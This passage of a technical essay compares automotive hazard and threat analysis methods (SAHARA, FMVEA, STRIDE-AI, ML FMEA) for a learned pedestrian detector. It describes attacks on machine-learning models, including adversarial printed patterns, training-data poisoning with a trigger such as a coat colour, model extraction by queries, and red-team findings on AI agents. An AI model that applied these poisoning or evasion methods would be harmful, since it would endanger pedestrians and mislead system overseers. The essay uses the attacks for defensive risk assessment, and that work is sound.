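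The survey left out SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS because they rely on text more than on formal models. The objection applies least to SAHARA, which keeps hazards and threats on separate lists until a threat reaches a safety goal. FMVEA uses one table but still labels each row as a failure or a threat. It overlooks conflicts because nobody has to compare the countermeasures. CHASSIS merges the most, but it is also the only one with a step for weighing safety measures against security measures. Conflicts stay visible if the team completes and records that step, but the objection applies in full if it runs out of time, as both air-traffic suppliers did.

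Keeping the analyses separate also causes problems. Lisova and colleagues note that the later a project reconciles its safety and security solutions, the more work it has to repeat. Eames and Moffett used the requirements of an air-traffic control system to show the problems of developing safety and security independently. They found that safety and security analysts are hard to bring together because they use different models of the system and different documents.

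Their objection is best read as advice to record the safety requirements and the security requirements before recording any compromise between them. A team that does this can still hold one meeting and draw one set of diagrams. It may also help to know where conflicts usually occur. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis offer a general classification of conflict areas across development and deployment, which a team could use as prompts.

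### Finding harms with one method and rating them with another

Torkildson proposes finding harms with CHASSIS and comparing some of them using FMVEA's scores. The proposal also applies to STPA, which, like CHASSIS, has no risk rating. The extra time looks modest, since rating risks took 10 of the 55 FMVEA hours on the boat, and another 10 hours would add about 12% to the CHASSIS total. But Torkildson's team did not try the combination.

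The grading might work as follows for the air-traffic radio, using made-up grades. Suppose an outsider with a transmitter wants to disrupt a particular airport. The airport is the main target (motivation 3), and the outsider has moderate skill (capabilities 2). A radio channel counts as a public network (reachability 3), and the equipment is commercially available (unusualness 2). The four grades add up to an attack probability of 10 out of 12.

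That score applies to two of the misuse cases the engineers found, impersonating the controller and regularly causing double transmissions. FMVEA grades the attacker and the target, but not the difficulty of the attack, so every attack by this outsider on this channel scores 10. Severity doesn't distinguish the two either, because both could end in a collision. The accidental double transmission gets no attack score, since nobody intends it. FMVEA would therefore treat the accident and the attack differently, although CHASSIS had helped the engineers see them as versions of the same event.

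A second difficulty is that FMVEA rates components, while a misuse case can involve several components or none. When an operator skips a safety procedure, for example, no part of the boat has failed. A team would have to assign such a harm to a component or leave it unrated, which may be why Torkildson suggests rating only "certain hazards".

SAHARA's scale might suit the deliberate harms better, although none of these studies proposes using it for them. SAHARA grades what an attack requires. Someone who only wants to cause double transmissions needs a transmitter (R = 2) and almost no knowledge (K = 0), but a convincing impersonation takes proficient knowledge of how controllers talk (K = 2). With T = 3 for both, the SecL is 3 for the double transmissions and 1 for the impersonation, so the team would have a reason to deal with the double transmissions first. The team would need to rewrite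 the level descriptions, which refer to car tools such as bus simulators, and rate the accidents separately. CHASSIS would add the systematic search for threats that Cioroaica and colleagues found missing from SAHARA.

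## Applying SAHARA to a learned component

No published study appears to apply SAHARA to a learned component. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023) lists SAHARA as suited to cars up to automation level 2, at which the driver still has to watch the road. The example car with the pedestrian detector is within that range, so its level of automation doesn't prevent the use of SAHARA.

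Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) published the closest related work, a joint HARA and TARA of camera perception in more highly automated cars, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They took five known weaknesses of neural networks, derived a hazard and a safety goal from each, and worked out how an attacker could exploit the same weakness. They rated five of nine threats as high risk, including manipulated images in a training set and a sticker that makes a network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and do not come from incident data or a panel of experts.

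Other work addresses parts of this problem. The review by Benyahya and colleagues includes TARA+, which rates how well a driver or an automated system could control the effects of an attack. Its developers demonstrated it on attacks against cameras and lidar. In a dissertation on cyber-physical security, Ghosh uses an "AI robustness factor" when rating the feasibility of attacks on an autonomous vehicle. Wu and colleagues tested language models as tools for carrying out the HARA, not as the component under analysis.

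### A missed pedestrian with nothing broken

HARA starts from malfunctions, such as a camera failure. A detector that misses a child because its training images showed only adults has not clearly malfunctioned. SMIRK's requirements allow a 7% miss rate, so a miss could kill someone without violating any requirement.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that a learned component's output can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process throughout. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, also consider safety-analysis methods developed for conventional systems poorly suited to learned perception.

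An ordinary HARA of the braking function would also list "no braking for a pedestrian", but with a failed camera or computer as the cause. The team could then meet the safety goal by showing that every part works. If the goal is read this way, a printed pattern doesn't threaten it, because every part still works, and SAHARA's last step can't link the pattern to the goal.

ISO 21448 supplies the missing kind of cause, a performance shortfall, in which the function works as designed but not well enough for the situation. To include shortfalls, a SAHARA team only has to widen the first step, listing both the ways each function could break and the ways it could fall short while working. HAZOP guide words help with both, since "no" and "late" describe a wrong output whatever the cause. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes a broader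 case for using ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the AI standards together.

The AI standard most relevant here is ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles. It names properties that a learned component may lack, such as robustness and the ability to generalise. Pavlitska and colleagues found its list too broad for camera perception and used five weaknesses from an earlier taxonomy. These make good prompts for the pedestrian detector (the examples are illustrative):

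| Weakness | Example in the pedestrian detector | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | It overlooks a child because the training images showed adults | Missed pedestrian |
| Inefficiency | It needs so much computing that it reports the pedestrian too late | Missed pedestrian |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers can't find out why it misses some people, so the fault stays in the next release | None by itself |
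| Lack of plausibility | It reports a person floating above the road | Ghost braking |
| Lack of robustness | A small change in the image changes the result | Either |

### Rating the shortfall

A team might rate the missed pedestrian S3, E3 and C1, which add up to 7 and give ASIL A. The C1 rating depends on an attentive driver. Pavlitska and colleagues rated adversarial inputs C3 because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. With C3, the missed pedestrian would get ASIL C.

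Exposure is easier to get wrong. A camera can fail in any weather, so the driving situation is separate from the cause of a malfunction. With a shortfall, the situation is part of the cause. A team might therefore write separate rows for pedestrians at dusk, in fog and with umbrellas, and grade each one E1, one step above "almost never". Each row then adds up to 5 and falls under quality management, although the hazard as a whole deserved ASIL A. It is safer to rate "pedestrian ahead, car does not brake" once and list dusk, fog and umbrellas as causes beneath it.

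Someone still has to write those conditions down. Wu and colleagues found that the language models often went wrong by leaving out details of the driving scenario, which are most of what the safety team needs to know for a learned component.

The wording of the safety goal also affects which threats SAHARA passes on to the safety analysis. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current functional-safety standards do not allow requirements with probabilities in them, yet no detector can meet a requirement to find everyone. A team might compromise with the goal "the car misses at most 7% of pedestrians". Over a million pedestrians, this would allow 70,000 misses, and a printed pattern that hides 200 people at one crossing would barely change the total. The pattern could kill someone without violating the goal, so SAHARA would not pass it on. The team can avoid this by keeping the vehicle's goal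 absolute ("the car brakes for a pedestrian in its path") and putting the error allowance in the detector's own requirements.

Pavlitska and colleagues instead entered "misclassification from crafted adversarial inputs" in the HARA as a hazard. This requires giving the attack an exposure grade, as if it were an operating condition like weather, and then rating it again in the TARA. SAHARA's division is cleaner here because it treats the missed pedestrian as the hazard and the attack as one of its causes.

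### A printed pattern that hides a person

An attacker could stick a printed pattern beside a crossing to hide people from the detector. Pavlitska and colleagues cite several demonstrations of such attacks on driving systems, including one from 2025 against traffic-light detectors. A car that fails to brake can kill someone, so T = 3. R and K depend on which attacker the team assumes. All the R, K and T ratings in this section are illustrative.

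| Attacker | R | K | T | SecL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist who designs a pattern using a copy of the detector | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A programmer who runs public tools on a similar detector | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Someone who prints a finished pattern | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The steering-lock device also rose from 1 to 4 when somebody put it on sale. But a seller has to build and post each device, while anyone can copy an image file for free. A pattern that works against one detector may still fail against another, or against the same detector after an update, so a team should assume K = 0 only if it has reason to think that a finished pattern would work on its own car.

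The level descriptions cause more trouble. K = 2 means proficient knowledge of the system's internals. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers find a network's internal structure and parameters very hard to understand. Read literally, then, hardly anyone would reach K = 2, including the people who built the detector. An attacker gains more from having a copy of the network than from understanding it, but SAHARA has no rule for whether a copy counts as a resource or as know-how. If an attacker has R = 1 and K = 1 before the copy is counted, the SecL is 3. Counting the copy as know-how (K = 2) lowers the SecL to 2, and counting it as an advanced tool (R = 3) lowers it to 1.

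A copy of the detector may not be hard to get, either. Every car sold contains one, and Rosenstatter and Olovsson note that the attacker can be the car's owner, who has physical access and unlimited time.

R and K also tend to fall as tools spread. According to Rosenstatter and Olovsson, 20 to 25 years can pass between the design of a security function and the end of the vehicle's life. A team that grades an attack in the concept phase is in effect predicting which tools will be public two decades later. Better defences could raise the grades again, but progress has been slow. The National Academies reported in 2025 that accuracy under attack on RobustBench, an established benchmark for resistance to adversarial attacks, had not risen much above 70%.

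Neither R nor K covers the attacker's need to be at the crossing. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the sticker's feasibility only medium because the attacker has to get physically close. ISO/SAE 21434 would help because it has a factor for opportunity, but it would not separate the designer of a pattern from the person who prints it. Its "elapsed time", as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, combines the time to find a weakness with the time to carry out the attack.

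### Tampering with the training data

Now suppose someone manipulates the training images so that the detector ignores people in coats of a certain colour. Again T = 3, and again the SecL depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | R | K | T | SecL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator who deliberately mislabels images | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| An outsider whose images the manufacturer collects from the web | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
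| An outsider who breaks into the manufacturer's network | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The annotator gets the highest level because the job provides everything needed for the attack. Very few people have that job, but the scales have no grade for access, so the annotator gets the same SecL as a passer-by with a printed pattern.

Pavlitska and colleagues rated poisoning as highly feasible, and more feasible than the sticker attack, because they judged it easy to inject images. This is reasonable for their scenario, in which the attacker uploads images to a dataset. A manufacturer that films roads and labels the images itself is harder to poison, so the sticker attack is probably more feasible there. Their rating is also a judgement about what an attacker could do, so it is weaker evidence than the demonstrations with physical patterns.

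They left the training pipeline and model updates out of the detailed analysis because, in their view, a network's weaknesses do not directly affect these assets. A SAHARA team should include both. In the pedestrian car example, tampered images enter through the training pipeline, and the model trained on them reaches the car through the update channel. A STRIDE search that begins at the camera would miss this entire attack path.

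### What the safety team does with the threats

Both threats have T = 3, so they go to the safety team, which attaches them to the same goal as dusk and fog. This can change the choice of safety measures. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more learned components with different designs, trained on different data by different teams. If each of three components independently missed 7% of pedestrians, all three would miss the same pedestrian in about one case in 2,900.

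A printed pattern undermines that calculation because all the cameras see the same crossing, and an attacker can try to design one pattern that works against all three detectors. Tampered images also undermine it if the teams buy data from the same supplier. A safety team that had considered only dusk and fog would have less reason to doubt the figure.

Morikawa and Matsubara's other main suggestion is an independent monitor that checks the learned component and brings the car to a safe state. This should resist both attacks better if the monitor doesn't rely on camera images. A radar that could trigger the brakes by itself might detect a person whom the pattern hides from the camera. But it would also react to harmless objects and cause more ghost braking, which the same team might rate S3, E4 and C3, giving ASIL D. SMIRK's radar would not help, because SMIRK brakes only after it has confirmed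 a pedestrian in the camera image.

### One act, many cars

A poisoned detector goes out through the update channel to every car that uses it. Rosenstatter and Olovsson point out that some vulnerabilities extend to every vehicle with parts from the same supplier. If several carmakers buy the same detector, poisoning it could therefore affect cars of several brands.

R, K and T do not record any of this. Suppose the manufacturer has 200,000 cars on the road. The break-in at its network gets SecL 1 and the finished pattern gets SecL 4, so a team that sorts by SecL deals with the pattern first. Yet the pattern endangers people at one crossing, while the break-in endangers people wherever the cars drive. T can't correct the order because both threats already have the maximum T value. The developers of SAHARA were aware of the general danger. *Threat and Risk Assessment Methodologies in the Automotive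 Domain*, whose lead author was also Macher, warns against assuming that car fleets are immune to automated remote attacks.

The pattern can also spread, since any passing car with the same detector is vulnerable and other people can print copies, but somebody has to put up a copy at each new crossing. The poisoned detector needs no further work from the attacker if its trigger is something common, such as a coat.

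Repair could also be slow. Over-the-air updates are the quickest way to deliver a corrected detector, but the manufacturer has to produce one first. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that engineers can't trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to validate the whole learned system again after each change.

### Small repairs and their costs

A team could fix most of these problems without touching the SecL table. The cheapest change is to rewrite the descriptions of R and K for learned components, for example like this:

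| Level | Resources (R) | Know-how (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No relevant skill |
| 1 | Everyday items, such as a printer | Can run existing tools |
| 2 | Public software and a similar detector | Can develop new attacks |
| 3 | A copy of the target detector, or access to its training data | (no such level) |

The new wording settles where a copy of the network belongs and counts access as something an attacker has to obtain. It also moves the dishonest annotator from SecL 4 to SecL 1, because access to the training data now means R = 3. SecL 1 is too low if hundreds of contractors have the same access, so the team should note how many people do. The new wording also makes SecLs harder to compare, because an R of 3 would mean something different for a printed pattern than for a false message on the car's internal network.

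The team can give a threat two SecLs, one for preparing the attack and one for repeating it. The printed pattern would then have SecL 1 for preparation and SecL 4 for repetition. Only threats that leave behind something reusable need a second pair of R and K grades. However, the team can no longer sort its list by a single number. It could sort by the higher SecL, but then almost every attack that leaves behind a reusable file would end up at SecL 4.

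Because R and K can change over time, each rating should have a date beside it, with a list of events that require a new rating, such as a leaked copy of the detector or a newly published tool. The manufacturer has to validate the system again after retraining, so it could review the ratings at the same time. The arithmetic stays simple, but the team can no longer finish SAHARA in the concept phase, because somebody has to maintain the ratings for as long as the cars are on the road.

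To record fleet-wide effects, the team could write F beside a threat if one act affects many cars without further work on each. The poisoned detector would get an F, but the printed pattern would not. Threats with T = 3 and an F would come first, whatever their SecL. The definition has to be this narrow because all cars of one model contain the same detector, so a looser one would put an F beside nearly every attack on it. DREAD's "affected users" would record the same thing in more detail, but it comes with four other criteria. The drawbacks of adding the letter are that the team would have to answer a yes-or-no question for each threat and that, awkwardly, the security level would no longer decide the order.

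A robustness factor like Ghosh's would be a larger change, because it could tie the rating to tests of the detector itself. The team would need new tests after every release and couldn't assume that a good result against one kind of pattern would hold for another. The National Academies note that formal guarantees of robustness cover only narrow classes of attack and don't scale to large networks. Benyahya and colleagues suggest that experts also record how confident they are in their ratings, which would take less work. For an attack that nobody has yet tried on the car in question, marking a K of 1 as "low confidence" is probably more accurate than giving the rating alone.

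## Applying FMVEA to a learned component and its training pipeline

FMVEA works upwards from the parts of a system, so the team has to describe how each part fails. This is difficult for a neural network, which has no internal parts that fail in ways an engineer could describe. A team using SAHARA could instead treat the pedestrian detector as a closed box whose errors contribute to a hazard of the whole car.

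As with SAHARA, no published study appears to apply FMVEA to a learned component. But engineers have adapted ordinary FMEA to machine learning, some by analysing what the component is supposed to do and others by analysing the steps that produce it. Other researchers have linked the failures of machine-learning projects to STRIDE. Together, they have done most of the preparation for an FMVEA.

### Where the parts list stops

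The example car has five parts, and the next step in FMEA would be to divide each into smaller parts. The camera has a lens, a sensor and a cable, and the effect of a broken cable is well known.

The smallest parts of the detector are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be millions of them. A team has no basis for calling a single weight "too high" or "too low", because no specification gives its correct value. Two training runs can produce detectors that work equally well but have quite different weights. The team also couldn't fill in the effect column for a weight that is "too high", because what a weight does depends on the other weights and on the image.

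Mauri and Damiani (2022) encountered this problem in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* when they listed how the assets of a machine-learning project can fail. They wrote that a model's parameters fail when the model performs its task poorly. That describes a failure of the whole model and doesn't help anyone find a faulty weight.

The weights file is easier to analyse. It can become corrupted in storage, or someone can replace it, and both are ordinary FMVEA entries. The memory and the processor can be analysed in the same way. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach to applications built on large language models. It treats the model as a single component and sorts 15 failure modes into errors in the model's reasoning, problems with the prompt and context it receives, and faults that appear afterwards in the surrounding software.

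### Failures of the function

A team that can't divide the network can still describe what its output should be and how it could be wrong. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the seven kinds of function failure in the car industry's FMEA handbook and adds an eighth, "early function". It also works out which kinds apply to which outputs. A continuous output, such as a distance, can be too large, but a categorical output, which takes one of a fixed set of values, can only be right, wrong or missing, apart from its timing, so "degraded" and "exceeding" function don't apply to it. The paper counts a wrong categorical value as "partial function".

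Campean and colleagues' case study is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers of such cars have complained that the system missed signs and that it braked harshly after detecting a limit that was too low. The sign reader has a categorical output, the speed limit, and a continuous one, the distance to the sign. The researchers analyse the two outputs separately because the distance can be right when the limit is wrong.

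The pedestrian detector also has two outputs, whether there is a pedestrian and where. The kinds of failure might apply to it as follows (the examples are illustrative):

| Kind of failure | Pedestrian detector | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No function | It sends no result | Missed pedestrian |
| Partial function | It reports an empty road when someone is there | Missed pedestrian |
| Degraded function | Its position estimates get worse as the camera mount loosens | Late or needless braking |
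| Intermittent function | It finds a person in one image and loses them in the next | Late braking |
| Unintended function | It reports a pedestrian on an empty road | Ghost braking |
| Exceeding function | It places the person farther away than they are | Late braking |
| Delayed function | Its result arrives after the car should have braked | Missed pedestrian |
| Early function | It reports someone as being in the road before they leave the pavement | Ghost braking |

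The difference between a missing result and a wrong one matters for the design because the braking logic can detect a missing result and warn the driver, but it can't distinguish a wrong report of an empty road from a correct one.

The taxonomy is less helpful for distinguishing between wrong values. Read strictly, a false alarm is also a wrong value at the right time, so it would fall under "partial function" with the missed pedestrian, although the two lead to opposite hazards. The table lists it under "unintended function" instead, because the handbook's description of unintended function includes operation without a command.

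Campean and colleagues also follow a handbook rule that is useful for analysing attacks, which is that a wrong input to a function counts as a failure of the function before it. A dirty lens therefore counts as a camera failure. But when someone sticks a printed pattern beside a crossing, the camera records the scene correctly, so the failure belongs to the detector and the team has to deal with it there.

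None of the eight kinds of failure refers to a cause, so the same entry can describe an accident or an attack, which suits FMVEA. But the team still has to find the causes, and for a learned component many of them lie in the training pipeline.

### Failures in the steps that produce the detector

Factories use process FMEA, a version of FMEA in which each row describes a step in making the product. For example, a row for "weld the door hinge" might have the failure mode "weld too short". *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to machine learning. It divides the pipeline into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and lists typical failures and remedies for each.

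Many of the failures are mundane. A slow data request can leave a model with training images from the wrong season. Camera and radar recordings can be slightly out of sync. A test set derived from the training data can make the model look more reliable than it is. For the example car, the data collection row might list "all the pedestrians are adults" as a failure mode, with the effect that the detector overlooks children.

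The original ML FMEA multiplies the usual ratings for severity, occurrence and detection into a risk priority number, so it has the problems that come with multiplying grades. Some of its remedies also don't address the failures they are listed for. Schmitt and colleagues suggest checking data quality when data arrives late, and documenting every transformation when the team has prepared poor input features. Good records make mistakes easier to trace, but they don't improve the features. Schmitt and colleagues recommend the template as a checklist, so a team could tick off a remedy that doesn't fix the failure.

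They left a worked demonstration for later. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on applying the method, with examples from autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. One of its two additions to the pipeline is "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Without this step, severity would be hard to rate, because a wrong label that is harmless in a holiday album could kill someone in a braking system.

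The other new step covers creating the "ground truth", the answers that training treats as correct, or the reward signals, the scores from which some systems learn. The original pipeline had no separate step for labelling, in which someone draws the boxes around pedestrians. The team can record wrong or missing boxes under the new step.

Schmitt and colleagues also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones proved ambiguous. Occurrence is probably the hardest to apply to machine learning. A factory can count the bad welds among thousands, but a team may train the final version of a detector only once.

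The ML FMEA covers attacks poorly. The 2025 version includes one explicit security failure, a breach during data ingestion that exposes sensitive data, and lists encryption, access controls and audit logs as remedies. These measures would also make it harder for an outsider to alter the images, but the entry is about secrecy, and a team could complete the template without considering sabotage. None of the 2026 paper's four main contributions concerns attacks.

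### From failure modes to threats

Mauri and Damiani's method, which they first presented in *STRIDE-AI*, fills much of this gap. The team carries out an FMEA on each asset of a machine-learning project, such as a dataset, a trained model or a design document, in four steps:

1. List what the asset is for.
2. Note what it needs from other assets.
3. Identify defects that could stop it from doing its job, with their causes or effects.
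4. Map these failure modes to threats.

In the third step, the team asks questions such as "What could go wrong with this asset?" and "How could the asset be abused or misused?", so it looks for accidents and attacks together. In the last step, the team decides which security property each failure violates and looks up the corresponding STRIDE threat.

Mauri and Damiani redefine the six properties for machine learning. Availability usually means that a system responds when needed. In their definition, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise. An attacker can therefore attack a model's availability by adding so many random samples to its training set that the model learns nothing, even if it still answers every request.

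Their entry for labelled data shows how well failures and attacks can fit together. Labelled data fails when enough items are missing, enough false items have got in, or enough labels are wrong. It makes no difference to the model whether a tired annotator or a saboteur is responsible. The same is true at other points in the pipeline. The following table pairs accidental failures from the ML FMEA with attacks that Mauri and Damiani list:

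| Pipeline step | Accidental failure | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The data is incomplete | A company publishes biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it |
| Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Someone prepares an image that changes its appearance when software resizes it |
| Tune the model | Poor evaluation leaves a model that works badly on new data | Someone alters a few validation items so that training stops too early |
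| Deploy the model | Poor monitoring hides a fall in performance | Someone replaces the model file with a poisoned one |
| Validate the model | An unrepresentative test set gives false confidence | Someone poisons the test cases so that the accuracy figure is misleading |

Some remedies improve both safety and security. Schmitt and colleagues advise against letting a model keep learning after deployment, because nobody has tested what it learns. Mauri and Damiani note that continued learning also gives attackers more chances to manipulate the model. Other remedies can improve safety but create a security risk. Schmitt and colleagues recommend a way to return to an earlier software release if a new one fails, but an attacker who could trigger the rollback might bring back a detector with a known weakness.

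Mauri and Damiani applied STRIDE-AI to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. At each station, a device records sensor readings and signs them digitally. The energy company's platform later adds labels and sends the data to a separate platform for training. The signatures make it hard to insert invented readings, but they don't cover the labels, so an attacker would find it easier to change the labels of real readings. For the pedestrian detector, a signature from the camera could likewise prove that an image is genuine, but not that someone had marked every pedestrian in it.

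In another attack on the solar power system, someone with access to the platform moves the model from a GPU to a CPU, which doubles the computing time and makes the predictions arrive out of date. In a car, either a similar attack or an overheated processor could make the brakes act too late, so both would be causes of "delayed function".

Mauri and Damiani scored three threats to the solar system with DREAD, this time rating each criterion from 1 to 10. The averages were 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all "medium risk", so the scores did little to help set priorities. Their advice on severity is more useful for FMVEA. They suggest carrying a failure's severity over to the threats associated with it, for example as a minimum. A team that rates accidentally missing a pedestrian as catastrophic would then have to give an attack that hides a pedestrian the same rating.

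### Attacks that break no access rule

STRIDE fits some attacks on learned components much better than others. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, an early taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, list eleven kinds of attack. They asked whether each one violates traditional rules about who may access a system or what they may do with it, and found that only four do. The last column below is an assessment made for this comparison:

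| Attack | Breaks a traditional access rule? | Fit with STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a model that other people download | Yes | Good: tampering |
| Exploiting a bug in the software around a model | Yes | Good: the threat depends on the bug |
| Copying a model by sending it many queries | No | Partial: information disclosure, but through permitted queries |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Partial: tampering, unless the attacker is allowed to edit the data |
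| Placing a misleading object in front of a camera | No | Poor: nobody alters any stored or transmitted data |

The trouble is that STRIDE defines tampering as changing data without permission, but a dishonest annotator has permission to edit labels, and anyone may stand beside a road. Copying a model can also look like normal use. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers recovered a credit-scoring model in ten minutes with 1,150 queries like those a customer might send.

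Experts also disagree about how to classify the same attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reports a healthy scan as abnormal. They say the attacker violates no access rule. In Shostack + Friends' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the article on STRIDE by Hernan and colleagues, disagrees. He points out that the attacker needs special privileges to put the altered image back into the hospital's records, and he considers this at least tampering.

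The disagreement is mostly about where the attacker is, which Shostack recommends marking on a diagram. In a hospital, the attacker needs access to a stored file. At a crossing, the attacker changes the scene before the camera records it, so Shostack's objection doesn't apply and Siva Kumar and colleagues are right.

Mauri and Damiani classify such attacks differently again. They list the attacks under raw data, for which they give the threats of spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, but not tampering. Two teams could therefore find the same attack and record it under different threats. Mauri and Damiani's definition of authorisation causes another problem for cars. It allows only authorised parties to present inputs to a model, but everyone who walks past a car presents an input to its pedestrian detector.

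Putting an attack in the wrong category does little harm as long as the attack is in the table. But Shostack would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to discover attacks that subtly alter inputs unless the analysts had special training. The six STRIDE categories can help analysts sort attacks on a learned component but are little help in finding them, so an FMVEA team should also go through a list of known attacks on machine learning.

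FMVEA already has a place for such a list. Schmittner and colleagues suggest taking software vulnerabilities from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-maintained list. According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), the attacks listed by Siva Kumar and colleagues are best understood as candidates for new CWE entries. Siva Kumar and colleagues call them "failure modes", but in FMVEA they would help fill the vulnerability column, for example with "a small change to the image can change the result".

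### Sorting failures by intent or by effect

Siva Kumar and colleagues also list six unintended failures. In one, a model works in the environment where its developers tested it but can't adapt to a different one. In another, fog, noise or a change in brightness causes errors. They also warn against neglecting realistic conditions, such as a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is more likely than one that an attacker has altered to fool a model.

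Dividing failures by intent suits FMVEA, which has separate columns for the causes of accidents and the causes of attacks. But a team that finds missing labels in an old dataset may never learn whether anyone left them out on purpose.

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) divides failures by their effects instead. (AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software.) A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure harms users or society, for instance when a system serves some people worse than others. Classifying failures by effect avoids guessing at motives, but many attacks on physical systems cause both kinds of failure. For example, poisoning a pedestrian detector compromises its integrity and can also lead to someone's death.

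Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes to the taxonomy. They draw on a year of tests on agents already in use by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. One is the disclosure of an agent's inner workings, such as the names of its tools. In a simple chatbot, such a leak mostly damages the company's reputation, but many of the red team's most harmful attacks on agents depended on it.

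This is good evidence against sorting an FMVEA table by severity alone. A team would probably rate such a disclosure "insignificant", as Schmittner and colleagues rated the stolen login details on the engine test stand, and sorting would put it at the bottom of the table. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent might be a leaked copy of the network, which causes no harm until someone uses it to design a pattern.

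The red team also succeeded with sequences of small steps, none of which clearly needed review. FMVEA has the same difficulty with multi-stage attacks because each row covers a single cause.

### Four ways to miss one pedestrian

A short FMVEA table for the example car might contain these rows. They are illustrative.

| Row | Cause or vulnerability | Random event or threat agent | Mode | Effect |
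|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural miss | Few training images show people at dusk | Someone crosses at dusk | The detector reports an empty road | The car does not brake |
| 2. Evasion attack | A printed pattern can change the result | Someone sticks one up beside a crossing | The detector reports an empty road | The car does not brake |
| 3. Mislabelled dataset | Tired annotators overlook people in grey coats | Someone in a grey coat crosses | The detector reports an empty road | The car does not brake |
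| 4. Poisoned dataset | Nobody checks the annotators' work | An annotator deliberately leaves out people in grey coats | The detector reports an empty road | The car does not brake |

The four rows differ only in their causes. They have the same mode and the same effect, which is catastrophic because a pedestrian could die. Rows 3 and 4 could even involve identical datasets, with boxes missing from the same images.

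A team that followed the 2014 method exactly would not see this as easily, because its mode column would hold failure modes in rows 1 and 3 and STRIDE threats in rows 2 and 4. It is better to describe the failure of the function in every row and put the STRIDE threat in its own column. Disagreements over STRIDE also matter less this way, because the team can group the rows by mode whichever threat it chooses.

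Rows 3 and 4 need a second table for the labelling step. Its failure mode is "boxes missing around people in grey coats", and the effect is that the detector learns to ignore these people. That effect becomes a cause in the detector's table. Campean and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which failures of lower-level functions are potential causes of failures above them. The levels are easy to mix up. For example, Schmitt and colleagues describe poor handling of missing values as a failure in their text but enter it as a cause in their template.

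With the rows side by side, the team can check how many each remedy covers. More pictures taken at dusk would help only with row 1. A second person who checks the labels would help with rows 3 and 4, but not equally. Suppose there are 100,000 images and the checker looks at a random 1,000. If tired annotators have made mistakes in 2% of all images, the checker should find about 20 mislabeled images. If a saboteur has altered only 50 carefully chosen images, the chance of finding even one is about 40%, and a single missing box would look like an ordinary mistake. Estimating the error rate is enough to deal with carelessness, but catching sabotage may require checking every image that an annotator changed.

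FMVEA also leaves some doubt about whether row 3 is a failure or an attack, because Schmittner and colleagues include "unintentional errors and omissions" among the aims of insiders. A team could therefore count the tired annotator as a threat agent and give the mistake an attack score. It is more sensible to enter honest mistakes as failures and keep the score for people who mean to cause harm, because the score includes motivation and the annotator has no target.

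### Scoring a printed pattern

The printed pattern in row 2 is a good test of FMVEA's attack score. Suppose the attacker is the "hacker" from the engine test stand, who has medium capabilities (2) and no special interest in the target (motivation 1). The detector is a standard model that many companies use, so its unusualness is 3. The remaining factor is reachability, which Schmittner and colleagues define by network connection.

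The pattern reaches the camera without a network, so a literal reading gives a reachability of 1. But the camera films a public road, where anyone can put something in front of it, so a team could reasonably treat the road as public access and choose 3.

| Reading of reachability | Motivation | Capabilities | Reachability | Unusualness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network connection | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
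| Open road counts as public access | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The difference is enough to reorder the table, even though the attack itself is the same. For example, the dishonest annotator in row 4 is a determined insider with little hacking skill (3 + 1) who uses commercially available labelling software (2) on a private network (2), for a total of 8. The annotator and pattern attacks are both catastrophic, so the team would deal with the annotator first under one reading and the pattern first under the other.

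For the test stand, Schmittner and colleagues rated the connection that each attack used. The car's update channel connects it to a public network, but the pattern doesn't use that channel, so the channel shouldn't affect the pattern's score. A team that rated the whole car would get 9 for the wrong reason. It could then lower the score to 7 by removing the update channel, without making the crossing any safer.

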